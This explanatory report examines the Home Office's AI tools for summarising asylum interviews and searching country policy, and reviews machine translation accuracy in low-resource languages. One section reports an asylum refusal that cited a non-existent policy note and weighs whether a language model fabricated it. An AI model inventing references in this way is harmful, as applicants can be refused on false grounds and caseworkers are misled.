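The Home Office's Asylum Case Summarisation tool shortens the English transcript of an asylum interview for the caseworker who decides the claim. The tool does not translate, but much of the transcript consists of an interpreter's words, which an officer typed, usually without understanding the original. The summary therefore adds a second point at which an applicant's account can change without anyone comparing the result with what the applicant said.

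Caseworkers also have a tool called Asylum Policy Search, which answers questions about the countries applicants come from. The Home Office tested both tools in 2024 and has since given them to all its asylum caseworkers. Much of what is known about their use since then comes from *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, which the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group published in October 2026 after a six-month investigation.

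### How the two tools work

Interview transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. The summarisation tool uses a large language model to write a short account of the claim from the transcript, so that a caseworker can learn the case quickly or return to it after a break. In the version the Home Office tested, the summary did not show where in the transcript each point came from, because the designers wanted to keep the tool simple. A caseworker who doubted a sentence had to search the transcript for its source.

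Asylum Policy Search works like a chatbot. A caseworker types a question, and the tool finds and summarises the relevant Country Policy and Information Notes, in which the Home Office sets out its position on the risks in a particular country. It also covers the department's answers to earlier requests for country information. Caseworkers are supposed to open the full document before relying on it.

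Both tools write new text, unlike a retrieval tool, which finds existing passages and displays them unchanged (Johari 2026). A generative model reconstructs the testimony, and the result depends on its training data, the wording of its instructions and how much it has to shorten the text. Like a machine translation, a summary can be fluent and wrong. It can also leave out something important, and a reader may not be able to tell from the summary that anything is missing.

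The Home Office has publicly described the model only as "a Large Language Model" (Illingworth, *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, 2026). Open Rights Group identifies it as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the department accesses through Microsoft's Azure service. WIRED reported that it was GPT-4, an earlier model in the same family, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The company Methods Analytics helped develop both tools, according to Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026).

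All asylum decision-makers have had the policy search tool since July 2025. The summary tool followed in April 2026, probably late in the month, because on 20 April the Home Office minister Mike Tapp still described its full rollout as "due" in a parliamentary answer on Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026). The next day his colleague Alex Norris told Parliament, in another answer on the site, that the department did not use AI to transcribe asylum interviews. Officers therefore still typed the transcripts that the tool summarised.

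### One answer, from interview to refusal

Suppose a man says in his own language, "My neighbour phoned to tell me the police had searched my mother's house. I was already hiding at my uncle's." The interpreter translates "hiding" as "staying" but gets everything else right, and the officer types, "I was already staying at my uncle's."

The AI tool condenses this to "Police searched his mother's house while he was staying with his uncle." The summary matches the transcript but omits the phone call. A caseworker who relies on it refuses the claim on the grounds that the man made no attempt to hide, although he says the police were looking for him, and that he has not explained how he knew about a search he did not see.

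The interpreter caused the first problem and the summary caused the second. The available checks catch different errors.

| Check | "Hiding" became "staying" | The phone call disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| A specialist compares the summary with the transcript | Missed | Can be caught |
| The caseworker reads the whole transcript | Missed | Can be caught |
| The man goes through the transcript with someone who reads both languages | Can be caught | Missed, because the transcript includes the call |
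| A second interpreter compares the recording with the transcript | Can be caught | Missed, for the same reason |
| His lawyer compares the refusal letter with the transcript | Missed, unless someone also translates the letter for him | Can be caught, but only after the refusal |

The specialist and the caseworker both treat the English transcript as the original. Even if the caseworker reads every page and finds the phone call, the refusal can still rest on the word "staying". The man and his adviser can correct that word if they find it in time, but they never see how the tool handled the rest of the transcript.

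A summary can also hide signs that the interpreting went badly. A transcript may show the applicant asking to hear a question again or answering a different one, and the officer rephrasing it several times. Lawyers and judges in the Australian cases used exchanges like these to work out what had gone wrong. A tool told to describe the claim would probably keep the final answer and omit the confusion that led to it.

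The two kinds of error add up. If interpreting errors affect a share *a* of cases, summary errors affect a share *b*, and the two occur independently, the share of cases with at least one error is

1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

Suppose, for illustration, that 10 per cent of cases contained an interpreting error and 20 per cent contained a summary error. If the errors were independent, 28 cases in every 100 would contain at least one. Someone who compared each summary with its transcript could find the 20 summary errors, but would miss the eight cases where only the interpreting was wrong. In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a muddled transcript is probably harder to summarise. At the same error rates, fewer applicants would then be affected overall, but more would have both problems.

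### The 2024 pilots

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes separate trials of the two tools. The department tested the summary tool in two decision-making units that were available to take part. Sixty caseworkers used the tool for eight weeks in May and June 2024, and 45 had it for eight weeks in September and October. In each phase, a comparison group of 15 worked without it. The caseworkers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without.

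Caseworkers with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32 per cent. This implies that a review took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 minutes with one. Some caseworkers said they saved little time because the summary did not show where to find information in the transcript.

Technical specialists checked all the summaries for accuracy before any caseworker saw them. They removed 9 per cent as inaccurate or incomplete, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. The Home Office did not publish the number of summaries removed.

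Reviewers then checked a sample of decisions with Calibre, the department's quality assurance tool. They approved a similar proportion from each group and attributed none of the faults they found to the summaries. The Home Office concluded that the summaries had not affected decision quality.

That conclusion applies only to summaries that had passed a specialist's check. The pilot did not show whether a caseworker would notice a bad summary, because the specialists had removed the ones they knew to be bad. The Home Office also did not report results by language, or separately for applicants who used an interpreter.

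After the first phase, 26 of the 60 caseworkers answered a survey. Only six of 45 answered one after the second, and the Home Office left out their answers. In the first survey, 77 per cent said the summary helped them understand the case quickly and 65 per cent wanted to keep using the tool, but only 42 per cent thought the summary contained the right amount of information, and 23 per cent were not fully confident in it. With 26 respondents, the first three percentages correspond to 20, 17 and 11 people. The 23 per cent figure, which critics of the tool often cite, seems to represent just six.

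The Home Office also interviewed 11 users, and none thought the summary had influenced their decisions, but this is weak evidence because people may not notice such an influence. Case outcomes did not differ significantly between the groups for the most common nationality, but the pilot was too small to test for differences among all groups of applicants.

The policy search trial ran from October to December 2024 in two other units. The 50 caseworkers who used the tool logged 270 cases, and the 30 who worked without it logged 214. Users saved an average of 37 minutes per case, about 12 before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. They reported that the tool gave enough information and references for 82 per cent of their queries. Of the 39 who answered the survey, 79 per cent were confident that the tool represented the policy notes accurately and 5 per cent were not, which would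 be two people. Just over half wanted to continue using it.

The Home Office warned that the units in these trials were not representative and that the data relied on staff reporting their own work. It recommended fixing the known problems before a full rollout and carrying out a larger evaluation afterwards. A minister told Parliament that the Cabinet Office had reviewed and agreed the evaluation methods, according to Parallel Parliament.

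In June 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which rules on disputes over public records, decided that the Home Office could withhold information about the evaluation. The exemptions covered the development of government policy and information supplied in confidence, according to the ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026).

### What the checks found after the rollout

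Open Rights Group worked with two MPs, Bell Ribeiro-Addy and Carla Denyer, who asked ministers eleven written questions and sent them two letters. The group combined the replies with the Home Office's responses to freedom of information requests.

Between April and July 2026, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries. Illingworth, who examined the ministers' answers and one of the information disclosures, reports that 139 passed and 45 failed. The failure rate of 22 per cent is correct for all 203 summaries, but 19 of them apparently neither passed nor failed. Without those 19, the rate is 24 per cent.

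The 19 may be summaries that the specialists flagged for another look. Illingworth explains that any summary that failed or was flagged went to a second review, where 30 out of 56 failed. But 45 failures and 19 flagged summaries would make 64, not 56. Perhaps eight were still waiting for their second review.

Open Rights Group gives both 22 per cent and 15 per cent as the share of summaries that were not fit for use, according to EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. The 15 per cent figure is the 30 second-stage failures divided by 203. It may be more accurate if the second reviewers corrected colleagues who had been too strict, but it is too low if some reviews were unfinished.

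The Home Office explained its marking system in September. Specialists score each summary on five criteria. A summary fails if they judge that it is not useful for getting to know the case, or if it scores 2 or below for consistency, which concerns factual accuracy. A low score for relevance, which includes whether the summary leaves out the most important facts, cannot fail it by itself. The missing phone call might therefore lower a summary's score without causing it to fail, though a very incomplete summary could still fail for not being useful.

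Open Rights Group calls these checks "dip sampling", a term for spot checks on a selection of cases, which need not be random. Neither EIN nor Illingworth explains how the specialists chose the 203 summaries. If they chose at random, the 95 per cent confidence interval (Wilson method) is 17 to 28 per cent for the first-stage failure rate and 11 to 20 per cent for the second-stage figure of 15 per cent. These ranges allow only for chance. The true rates could be well below them if the specialists concentrated on summaries that looked doubtful, or higher if they picked simple cases.

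Open Rights Group points out that both figures are higher than the pilot's 9 per cent. It also acknowledges that the procedure for failing a summary was unclear, and the two sets of checks differed in several ways.

| | Pilot | Live use |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | All of them, before use | 203, by an unexplained selection |
| Grounds for rejection | Inaccurate, or information missing | Not useful for getting to know the case, or a low consistency score |
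| Share rejected | 9 per cent | 22 per cent at first review, 15 per cent at second |
| Cases | Two units that were available | Caseworkers across the asylum system |

The rise is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish that the tool has become less accurate. An accurate but unhelpful summary that might have passed in the pilot could fail in live use, and a summary with a missing fact might pass now even though it could have been removed in the pilot.

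### Why so few checks matter

Open Rights Group calculates that the specialists checked 0.3 per cent of the summaries the tool produced between April and July. The Home Office has not disclosed the total number of summaries, so the calculation uses an estimate of about 70,000, based on an average of 17,515 cases a month over four months.

This estimate is probably too high. The rollout was incomplete on 20 April, so the tool was in full use for less than four months. Some cases may also have had no interview to summarise. Since 2023, for example, the Home Office has been able to decide some claims from countries such as Afghanistan and Syria without a full interview, according to the Asylum Information Database. But even if there were only 35,000 summaries, the specialists would have checked 0.6 per cent of them.

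Checking a small share of summaries is enough to estimate the failure rate, because a random sample of 203 gives almost the same confidence interval whether it comes from 35,000 summaries or 70,000. But it doesn't protect the applicants whose summaries nobody checked. In the pilot, a specialist checked each summary before it could reach a caseworker, whereas in live use the caseworker is usually the only person who could notice a fault.

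Caseworkers can report bad summaries to a dedicated inbox, but it received only seven reports in four months. The specialists found 45 failures in a few hundred summaries, so the whole workforce probably came across more than seven. Caseworkers may have missed the others or noticed them without reporting them. The department's monthly quality check covers whether caseworkers read all the evidence, but not whether the summary was accurate.

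The policy search tool has even less supervision. Before the summaries went live, a minister said in an answer that specialists were still testing the tool with the country policy team and that the department logged every question for auditing, according to Parallel Parliament. The new minister, Anna Turley, confirmed to the MPs that the testing had stopped by August 2026.

The Home Office does not plan an independent audit of either tool, saying they are "still in early deployment and iteration". Neither tool is on the government's public register of algorithms. The department told Illingworth's sources that it was completing the records retrospectively, though the courts service and the prosecution service have already registered their own summarising tools.

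It is also unclear whether the tools have made the system faster. Open Rights Group found that the average monthly number of first asylum decisions since April 2026 was about 42 per cent lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision was 29 per cent longer. Staffing and many other factors affect these figures, so they do not prove that the tools slowed decisions. However, a saving of 23 minutes on one task is small compared with a wait that also includes time in a queue.

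### Who can see and correct the record

Applicants receive the interview transcript and can send in corrections, but those who do not read English need help from someone who knows both English and their own language.

Asylum seekers do not receive the summary. Turley wrote in August that they "are not specifically told AI has been used" in considering their claim, and the Home Office did not tell the people interviewed during the pilot either. An applicant could try to obtain the summary by requesting their personal data, but would first need to know it existed. If a mistake in the summary leads to a refusal, the letter may contain the mistake with no indication of where it came from.

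An AI summary can shape a caseworker's view of a claim before they have opened the transcript, and they may then read the transcript looking for what the summary led them to expect. The Home Office could reasonably answer that applicants have never seen a caseworker's private notes either, but a caseworker who makes notes has at least read the passages they describe.

Sharing the summary with the applicant could help catch other mistakes besides the tool's own. The summary is much shorter than a 50-page transcript, so it would be cheaper to have a second interpreter read it back. The man in the example would hear that he had been "staying" with his uncle and could say that he was hiding. He might also ask why his neighbour's phone call was not mentioned. This would be one of the few checks that could catch both errors, provided it took place before the decision and the caseworker still read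 the full transcript.

### The legal opinion and the Home Office's reply

In March 2026 Open Rights Group published *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion it commissioned from the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson. They concluded that parts of the Home Office's practice are likely unlawful, particularly its failure to tell applicants about the tools. EIN reports that they identified possible breaches of procedural fairness, data protection law and equality law.

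The most direct of these arguments is procedural fairness. Applicants can't answer a point against them that they don't know about, or point out errors in a summary they have never heard of. The barristers also warned that the Home Office may breach the UK GDPR, Britain's main data protection law, if it denies people the chance to correct inaccurate summaries of their personal data.

Public bodies must also consider how their decisions affect groups such as ethnic minorities and disabled people. The barristers thought the tools might not meet this duty. Eleven months before the opinion, the Home Office had said in its pilot evaluation that its equality assessments showed it met the duty. It acknowledged in the same document that the pilot was too small to test for every difference in outcome.

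The opinion also criticises the department for not following the *AI Playbook*, the government's guidance on using AI safely. Guidance is not legislation, so departing from it is not automatically unlawful, but a public body normally needs a good reason to ignore its own published policy. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) uses more cautious wording than the opinion, saying the tools "could be unlawful".

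The barristers' legal opinion does not bind a court, and no judge has yet tested its arguments against the Home Office's evidence. Open Rights Group is also campaigning for a ban on these tools. But the Home Office has confirmed that it doesn't tell applicants about the AI, which is the most important fact for the fairness argument.

A Home Office spokesperson gave WIRED the department's main defence, that trained caseworkers decide claims and the tools only help them navigate interview records and policy information. Norris had also told Parliament in June that AI "does not make decisions on Asylum applications", according to Parallel Parliament.

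Even if this is true, it does not answer the barristers' objection, because a caseworker can make the final decision based on a false summary that the applicant had no chance to correct. The defence is much stronger if the caseworker has read the whole transcript, as ministers say they must.

Illingworth doubts that this is compatible with the time saving. He argues that the 23 minutes saved were minutes of transcript review, so the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the transcript. That goes a little too far, because someone who already knows the outline of a claim can read a long document faster, and some of the saving may have come from not having to reread it later. But the Home Office measured how long the review took, not how much of the transcript caseworkers read, so the pilot cannot rule out that they skipped parts of it. Recording which pages a caseworker opened,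 and for how long, would be a better test.

New caseworkers are also less likely to sense that a summary is missing something. *An inspection of asylum casework*, the borders inspector's report covering June to December 2025, examined recruitment, training and quality checks. According to EIN's summary of the report, annual turnover among decision-makers was 42.2 per cent, and those who left had typically spent only about 11 months in the job. The inspectors blamed weaknesses in decision quality partly on shortened training and a management focus on productivity. These conditions make a tool that quickly outlines each case attractive, although new staff are the least prepared to challenge it.

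The inspector had already found that the "effectiveness and reliability" of one of the AI tools "were varied". In October 2026 the inspectorate asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing topics for the following year, but would not confirm whether it planned to investigate. The Home Office says it monitors the tools regularly and will publish updated evaluations.

### A policy document that did not exist

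The Law Platform's *UK judge questions Home Office's alleged AI use* describes a case that an Upper Tribunal judge dealt with in July 2026. A woman said that her husband, a powerful convicted criminal, would kill her if she returned to Morocco. The Home Office refused her claim, saying that Morocco could protect women in her position. It cited a Country Policy and Information Note from July 2021 that nobody could find.

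The judge could not find the note in public records, and the Home Office's country policy team could not confirm that it had ever been written. The judge concluded, "It appears that no such CPIN has ever existed," and questioned whether the department had used AI.

A language model could plausibly have invented the reference. Such models can produce convincing false references, and some lawyers have cited non-existent cases in court filings as a result. But a caseworker could also have copied the wrong country or date from another letter. The missing note proves that the refusal relied on a false reference, but it does not prove that either Home Office tool produced it.

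The date of the refusal would help narrow down the source of the reference. Caseworkers outside the pilot did not have Asylum Policy Search until July 2025, so an earlier refusal by one of them would point to human error or other software. If the caseworker did have the tool, the Home Office could look up the questions and answers in its logs. The department relies on caseworkers to catch errors from its AI tools by opening the full policy note before using it. The same check was supposed to catch this reference, whatever its source, but nobody can have carried it out.

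## How reliable current models are in the languages asylum seekers speak

The Home Office's summary tool works from English, the language in which models have the most training text. Translating a statement from Pashto or Tigrinya is harder, and accuracy depends heavily on the language and the age of the software. In November 2026 the newest general models averaged above 90 out of 100 on a test that includes Pashto, Sorani Kurdish and Haitian Creole. For Tigrinya and Dari the available scores are older and much lower, and the main tests don't include Rohingya or the Mayan languages K'iche' and Mam. None of these scores measures how often a translation changes a fact that matters to the claim, which would be the most useful figure for an asylum judge.

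### Why quality differs between languages

Some widely spoken languages have little digital text from which translation software can learn. Pashto has 45 to 55 million speakers, yet *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) puts it at level 1 on a scale from 0 to 5 for digital resources. Ghosh and Chatterjee (2024) explain in *Misgendering and Assuming Gender in Machine Translation when Working with Low-Resource Languages* that the volume of text online reflects colonial history and early internet access more than the number of speakers. Dawson (2022) reports in *Lost in Translation at the Border* that one researcher had 13 million pairs of matching sentences for Spanish and English but only about 15,000 for English and K'iche'.

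Reliability also depends on the kind of text. According to *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), a report from Meta's AI researchers, large multilingual collections contain plenty of formal and religious writing but little dialect or everyday speech. In *Low-resource Machine Translation*, Merx, Correia and colleagues (2024) compared 100,000 requests to a translation service with the largest public collection of text in Tetun, the most widely spoken language in Timor-Leste. Daily life and personal experiences made up 49 per cent of the text people translated out of Tetun but only 9 per cent of the collection, where 83 per cent of the text dealt with government and social issues.

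An asylum statement is a personal story, so it probably resembles what people typed into the Tetun service more than the text the software was trained on. Dari has a similar gap. Earlier Dari collections consisted of news reports or reactions to events, and *Structural Stress and Learned Helplessness in Afghanistan* (2026) presents what appears to be the first collection of first-person accounts of stress in the language.

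Models also learn many languages partly through English, and English grammar can then add information missing from the source. Bengali pronouns, for example, do not distinguish "he" from "she". Ghosh and Chatterjee describe a 2023 experiment in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, translated Bengali sentences about people's jobs and made doctors "he" and nurses "she". When translating into Bengali, it turned the English singular "they" into a plural. The researchers found similar problems in Farsi.

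GPT-3 is long out of date, but even a better model cannot tell a person's gender from a Farsi sentence that does not indicate it. If a gay Iranian man writes about his partner and the software chooses "she", the English translation removes the basis of his claim. A model that uses the rest of his statement may choose correctly if the partner's gender is clear there.

Translation software may mishandle a dialect by treating it as the nearest standard language. *LLMs for Low-Resource Dialect Translation Using Context-Aware Prompting* (2025) tested five models on translation between Bangla and Sylheti, a related variety with far less written text. Adding information about the dialect to the prompt reduced the errors that annotators marked in 200 samples, including overly literal translations, but a user can add that information only if they know which dialect is involved. DVO16, the Ahwazi Arab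 in the Australian case, had an interpreter for the wrong kind of Arabic, and a user who selects "Arabic" in an app could make the same mistake.

Spelling and script can have an even larger effect. Many people type their language in Latin letters on a phone. Ticona and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, cite research in which language models were worse at judging the urgency of health messages in six South Asian languages when the messages were typed this way. Tajik is closely related to Dari, but people in Tajikistan write it in Cyrillic. According to *Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), almost all the open models tested on Persian, Dari and Tajik failed badly on the Tajik script, with scores as low as 1 out of 100.

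Names that are also ordinary words, such as Carlos's home city of Belo Horizonte, are difficult to translate. *Hy-MT3* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Chinese company Tencent's own software. The earlier model translated the personal name Xia Yuyu as "summer rains", but the November 2026 version recognised it as a name.

Even leading models can get dates and numbers wrong. *Tigrinya Number Verbalization* (2026) tested six of them on writing 100 numbers, dates, times and similar items in Tigrinya words. The models did moderately well on simple numbers and sums of money but much worse on the other categories, and some answers contained words from Amharic, a related language. Because the test involved converting digits into Tigrinya words, it does not measure how often models would mistranslate a date in a Tigrinya statement into English.

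The evidence on words for relatives and military ranks is thinner and comes mainly from Muhammed Yaseen, the translator who told Rest of World in 2023 that the tools he had tried could not translate some of these words from Dari dialects. Specialist vocabulary is still a weakness. Zheng and colleagues found a terminology problem in 18 per cent of 5,000 samples translated by their largest new model, though they did not report how many involved ranks or relatives.

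Transcribing speech before translating it can introduce further errors. *Benchmarking Multilingual Speech Models on Pashto* (2026) reports that SeamlessM4T v2, a Meta speech model from 2023, had word error rates of 44 and 40 per cent on two sets of Pashto recordings. The word error rate is the number of words the software got wrong, left out or added, as a share of the words spoken. Even a good translation program cannot reliably recover much of the story from such a transcript. Newer speech systems may do better.

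Translating a photographed document poses a similar problem if one program extracts the text and another translates it. In a test by Zheng and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol met 52 per cent of a weighted checklist of translation requirements when it worked only from text that a separate program had extracted from images. They warn against comparing this score with scores for clean text. The translator could not recover letters that the first program had misread, but a model that looks at the image itself might be able to.

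### How researchers score a translation

The oldest automatic scores measure overlap with a reference, a translation that a person has already made. BLEU counts matching words and short phrases. A variant called spBLEU counts pieces of words, which suits a wider range of scripts. Another score, chrF, counts matching runs of one to six characters. If *P* is the average share of the output's runs that also appear in the reference, and *R* is the average share of the reference's runs that appear in the output, then

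chrF = 5*PR* / (4*P* + *R*)

The result is usually multiplied by 100. The formula gives *R* more weight, so leaving something out costs more than adding something.

This method can score a wrong translation higher than a correct one, as with the orchard sentence from the Afghan example. If the reference translation is "I hid in the orchard until morning", the wrong translation "We hid in the orchard until morning" scores about 95. A correct one, "I stayed hidden among the fruit trees till dawn", scores about 18 because it uses different words.

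Learned scores are designed to solve this. One of them, COMET, is a neural network trained on people's ratings of translations. It takes the source text, the machine translation and usually a reference translation, and predicts the rating a person would give. It can recognise that "till dawn" and "until morning" mean much the same, but its predictions have less basis in languages with few or no ratings in its training data.

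Researchers now often use large language models to judge translations. In the 2026 round of WMT, an annual machine translation competition, organisers compared automatic scores with human judgements in eight translation directions. Zheng and colleagues reproduce the results. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with human judgements, the best language-model judges reached about 0.83, compared with 0.75 for chrF and 0.74 for a 2022 version of COMET. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on another translation model, rejects two newer learned scores because they no longer track human judgement well.

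The North team instead had GPT-5.6 Sol score adequacy and fluency separately, then averaged the two scores. This is reasonable for comparing products, but a perfectly fluent sentence with the wrong meaning could earn about half marks, so an asylum lawyer would want to see the adequacy score by itself.

An automatic score can also be reliable in one language and unreliable in another. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) compared overlap scores with native speakers' judgements in two West African languages. The scores ranked the systems exactly as the speakers did for Fongbe, but agreed only weakly with them for Hausa. COMET or chrF results for Tigrinya therefore need to be checked separately against Tigrinya speakers' judgements.

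Human error marking gives the most useful detail. In MQM, a common method, a bilingual annotator marks each error, names its type (such as omission or mistranslation) and grades its severity, and each error adds a penalty to the total. Some projects rate different kinds of mistake separately. For *Alexandria* (2026), a collection of translations into Arabic dialects, native speakers rated meaning from 1 to 5, ignoring grammar and style. They separately checked whether the translation used the right gendered forms, since the Arabic word for "you" depends on whether the person addressed is a man or a woman.

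People often disagree about how good a translation is. Zheng and colleagues had ten professional annotators score 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100. For a typical translation, the standard deviation of the ten scores was about 16 points. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) also found low agreement between people, and on some tasks models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. A trustworthy test of asylum translations would need at least two annotators for each text and a way to settle their disagreements.

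The reference translations can be wrong too. *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025) reports a new human review of FLORES+, a widely used set of test sentences translated into many languages. Annotators found 13 critical errors in the sentences they checked in Jinghpaw, a language of Myanmar, and marked only one sentence as fully correct. Software that translated those sentences correctly could score lower because its output differed from the faulty references.

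In that check, an error counted as critical if it made the content "unfit for use", for example because the essence of the message was lost. The change from "I" to "we" in the Afghan woman's statement was the error that mattered in her asylum file, but it might not count as critical by this standard, since the English was clear and most of the message survived.

### Why a high average can hide a critical error

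A translation can have a high average score and still contain a serious error. If 149 sentences of a 150-sentence statement score 100 and one scores 0, the average is 99.3, even if the mistranslated sentence says the applicant was among the soldiers rather than hiding from them.

Zheng and colleagues give a real example of the same problem. Their largest new model averaged 91.3 out of 100 on 5,000 samples of everyday translation work. Yet the automatic judge found at least one mistranslation in 31.8 per cent of the samples and an omission or addition in 5.5 per cent. Most of the mistranslations must have been fairly mild, since only 2.2 per cent of the samples scored below 60. But the judge graded them as general translation errors, without accounting for which details somebody might later rely on.

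They did not publish the same breakdown for the leading American models. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 92.5 on these samples, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 92.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 90.3. With such similar averages, mistranslations had probably not disappeared from these models' output, though their types and severity could differ.

Even a low error rate adds up over a long document. If each sentence has a chance *p* of containing a critical error, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in *n* sentences is

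1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Chance of a critical error per sentence | Expected number in 150 sentences | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.5 | 78 per cent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.15 | 14 per cent |
| 1 in 2,900 | 0.05 | 5 per cent |

These rates are illustrations, because nobody has published a measured rate for asylum statements. A program that translates 99 sentences in 100 correctly would seem excellent to most users, but it would make at least one critical error in more than three-quarters of statements this long.

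Real errors are not independent, however. Software that mistranslates a dialect word for "cousin" once will probably do so each time the word appears. Suppose the average error rate is still 1 in 100, but all the errors fall in one statement out of ten, where the rate is 1 in 10. About 10 per cent of statements would then contain errors, instead of 78 per cent, but each affected statement would contain about 15. Most of the affected statements could come from speakers of one dialect, while almost everyone else gets a good translation.

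Repeated errors can also be harder to spot. A reader might be suspicious of a statement that calls the same man "uncle" in one paragraph and "cousin" in another, but one that says "uncle" throughout looks consistent until the applicant gives an interview.

The calculation also treats every sentence as equally difficult and important, but the sentence about why the police came may be longer and more confused than the one giving the applicant's place of birth. A model that reads the whole statement at once can use a later sentence to interpret an earlier one correctly, or carry an early misunderstanding through to the end. The result is only the chance that an error enters the English. An error may not lead to a wrongful refusal, because someone may correct it or the judge may believe the applicant anyway.

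### Scores from 2025 and 2026

The worst recent results come from open models, which anyone can download and which appeal to charities with little money. Ticona and Anastasopoulos tested four of them in June and October 2025 on translations of Covid-19 information from English. As a rule of thumb, they treat an spBLEU score below 20 as a sign of significant information loss and a score above 35 as a sign that the translation is understandable. The best score any of the models got was 16.8 for Tigrinya and 20.8 for Sorani, and two of the models scored below 15 for Dari. Ticona and Anastasopoulos advised against machine translation for critical uses in Tigrinya and Sorani.

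Those models were small or ageing, and none was among the leading commercial systems. The scores also measure translation out of English, whereas an asylum statement has to be translated into English. Ticona and Anastasopoulos found that translation into English was consistently better. Alastruey and colleagues observed the same imbalance across many more languages. Models could often interpret a rare language but not write it, and sometimes produced fluent text unrelated to the source. Software may therefore translate an asylum seeker's statement into English better than it translates a refusal letter into their language.

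Commercial systems also scored low in Pashto on the same kind of Covid-19 material. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) reports BLEU scores from 2026 for translation from English. For Pashto, Google Translate scored 24.6, OpenAI's GPT-4o 17.5, its newer GPT-5.4 15.4 and a Claude model 10.3. For Latin American Spanish, all the systems scored between 51 and 57.

It would be surprising if GPT-5.4 were really worse at Pashto than GPT-4o, which came out in 2024. Its translations may have been good but worded less like the reference, as in the orchard example. BLEU scores in different languages are not strictly comparable, because word endings and spelling vary. The scores are a reason to have Pashto speakers examine the output, but they cannot show how many sentences had the wrong meaning.

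The November 2026 results from Zheng and colleagues are much more encouraging. They tested current models on translation to and from English in 64 lower-resource languages, including Pashto, Sorani and Haitian Creole. Scored out of 100 by two language-model judges, GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 93.8, Gemini 4 Argon 94.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 95.1. The same models' scores were close to these for translation between English and 31 other, mostly larger languages. A different judging method gave lower averages, between 88 and 91, but the gap between the two groups of languages was still small.

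Smaller models have also improved quickly. Tencent's 7-billion-parameter translation model from May 2026, which did not officially cover these 64 languages, averaged 38.8 when translating between them and English. Its November successor, trained to cover them, averaged 90.4. The general finding from 2025 that small open models cannot handle such languages is therefore out of date. The advice against using machine translation for Sorani is probably also out of date for the best current models, though a separate Sorani score would be better evidence than an average.

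The choice of tool still makes a large difference. Microsoft Translator averaged 79.4 on the same test, about 15 points below the leading general models. Those models ran in a "thinking" mode, which works through the problem before answering and may not be available in a free app. The test did not include Google Translate.

| Language | Latest separate result | In the November 2026 average? |
|---|---|---|
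| Pashto | From English: 24.6 for Google, 15.4 for GPT-5.4 (BLEU, 2026) | Yes |
| Sorani Kurdish | From English: 20.8 for the best of four open models (spBLEU, 2025) | Yes |
| Haitian Creole | Most small models could write only a few coherent sentences (September 2026) | Yes |
| Dari | From English: below 15 for two open models (spBLEU, October 2025) | No, though another part of the test covers Persian |
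| Tigrinya | From English: 16.8 for the best of four open models (spBLEU, June 2025) | No |
| Rohingya | None in these tests | No |
| K'iche' and Mam | None in these tests | No |

The Haitian Creole result comes from *Evaluating Cultural Awareness of LLMs for Haitian Creole* (2026), in which researchers asked general models with roughly 4 to 14 billion parameters to write short stories. Most models lost coherence within a few sentences, including some that officially support the language. Writing a story is a different task from translating a statement, so this does not contradict the high November average, but it does show that official support for a language guarantees little about how well a model handles it.

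An average over 64 languages can also hide a failure in one of them. Claude's average was 95.1, so if 63 of the languages averaged 96, the last could have scored only 40. Nothing suggests that this happened with Pashto, but the published average cannot rule it out.

The choice of judge may also have affected the ranking. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was one of the two models that marked this test, and it also competed, coming first when it used its thinking mode. Under the other judging method, which used an OpenAI model, Claude came first. Zheng and colleagues checked their method against human judgments in Chinese and English and in the eight WMT directions, but that doesn't show that it works for Pashto. The risk is smaller for translation into English, because the judge can compare the output with an English reference.

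Tigrinya is the most worrying gap among the larger languages, since many refugees from Eritrea speak it. *Natural Language Processing for Tigrinya* (2025) found that most earlier studies had trained their systems on fewer than 20,000 sentence pairs, and that mistranslation and omission were still frequent. *Low-Resource English-Tigrinya MT* (2025) describes a system with its own way of splitting Tigrinya words, which carry a lot of grammar and are written in the Ge'ez script. The newest general models may have improved as much in Tigrinya as in other languages, but the November test doesn't show whether they have.

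### The Taraaz study of answers to refugees' questions

In 2025, Respond Crisis Translation and Taraaz, a human rights research organisation, tested how chatbots answer questions from refugees and asylum seekers. The study did not test the translation of asylum statements, though it is often relevant to arguments about asylum translation. Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation* confuses answering questions with translating by describing some of the chatbots' answers as AI translations.

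The researchers wrote 120 prompts about matters such as healthcare, asylum procedures, school enrolment and digital surveillance. They put them to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small in English and in Arabic, Farsi, Pashto or Sorani. Eight of Respond's linguists then carried out 655 evaluations, comparing the answer in English with the answer in the other language. According to Taraaz's *Multilingual Humanitarian Response Eval (MHRE)* (2025), the public dataset from the study, they rated six qualities:

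- whether the person could act on the answer
- factual accuracy
- tone and empathy
- non-discrimination
- safety and privacy
- whether the model refused or withheld information

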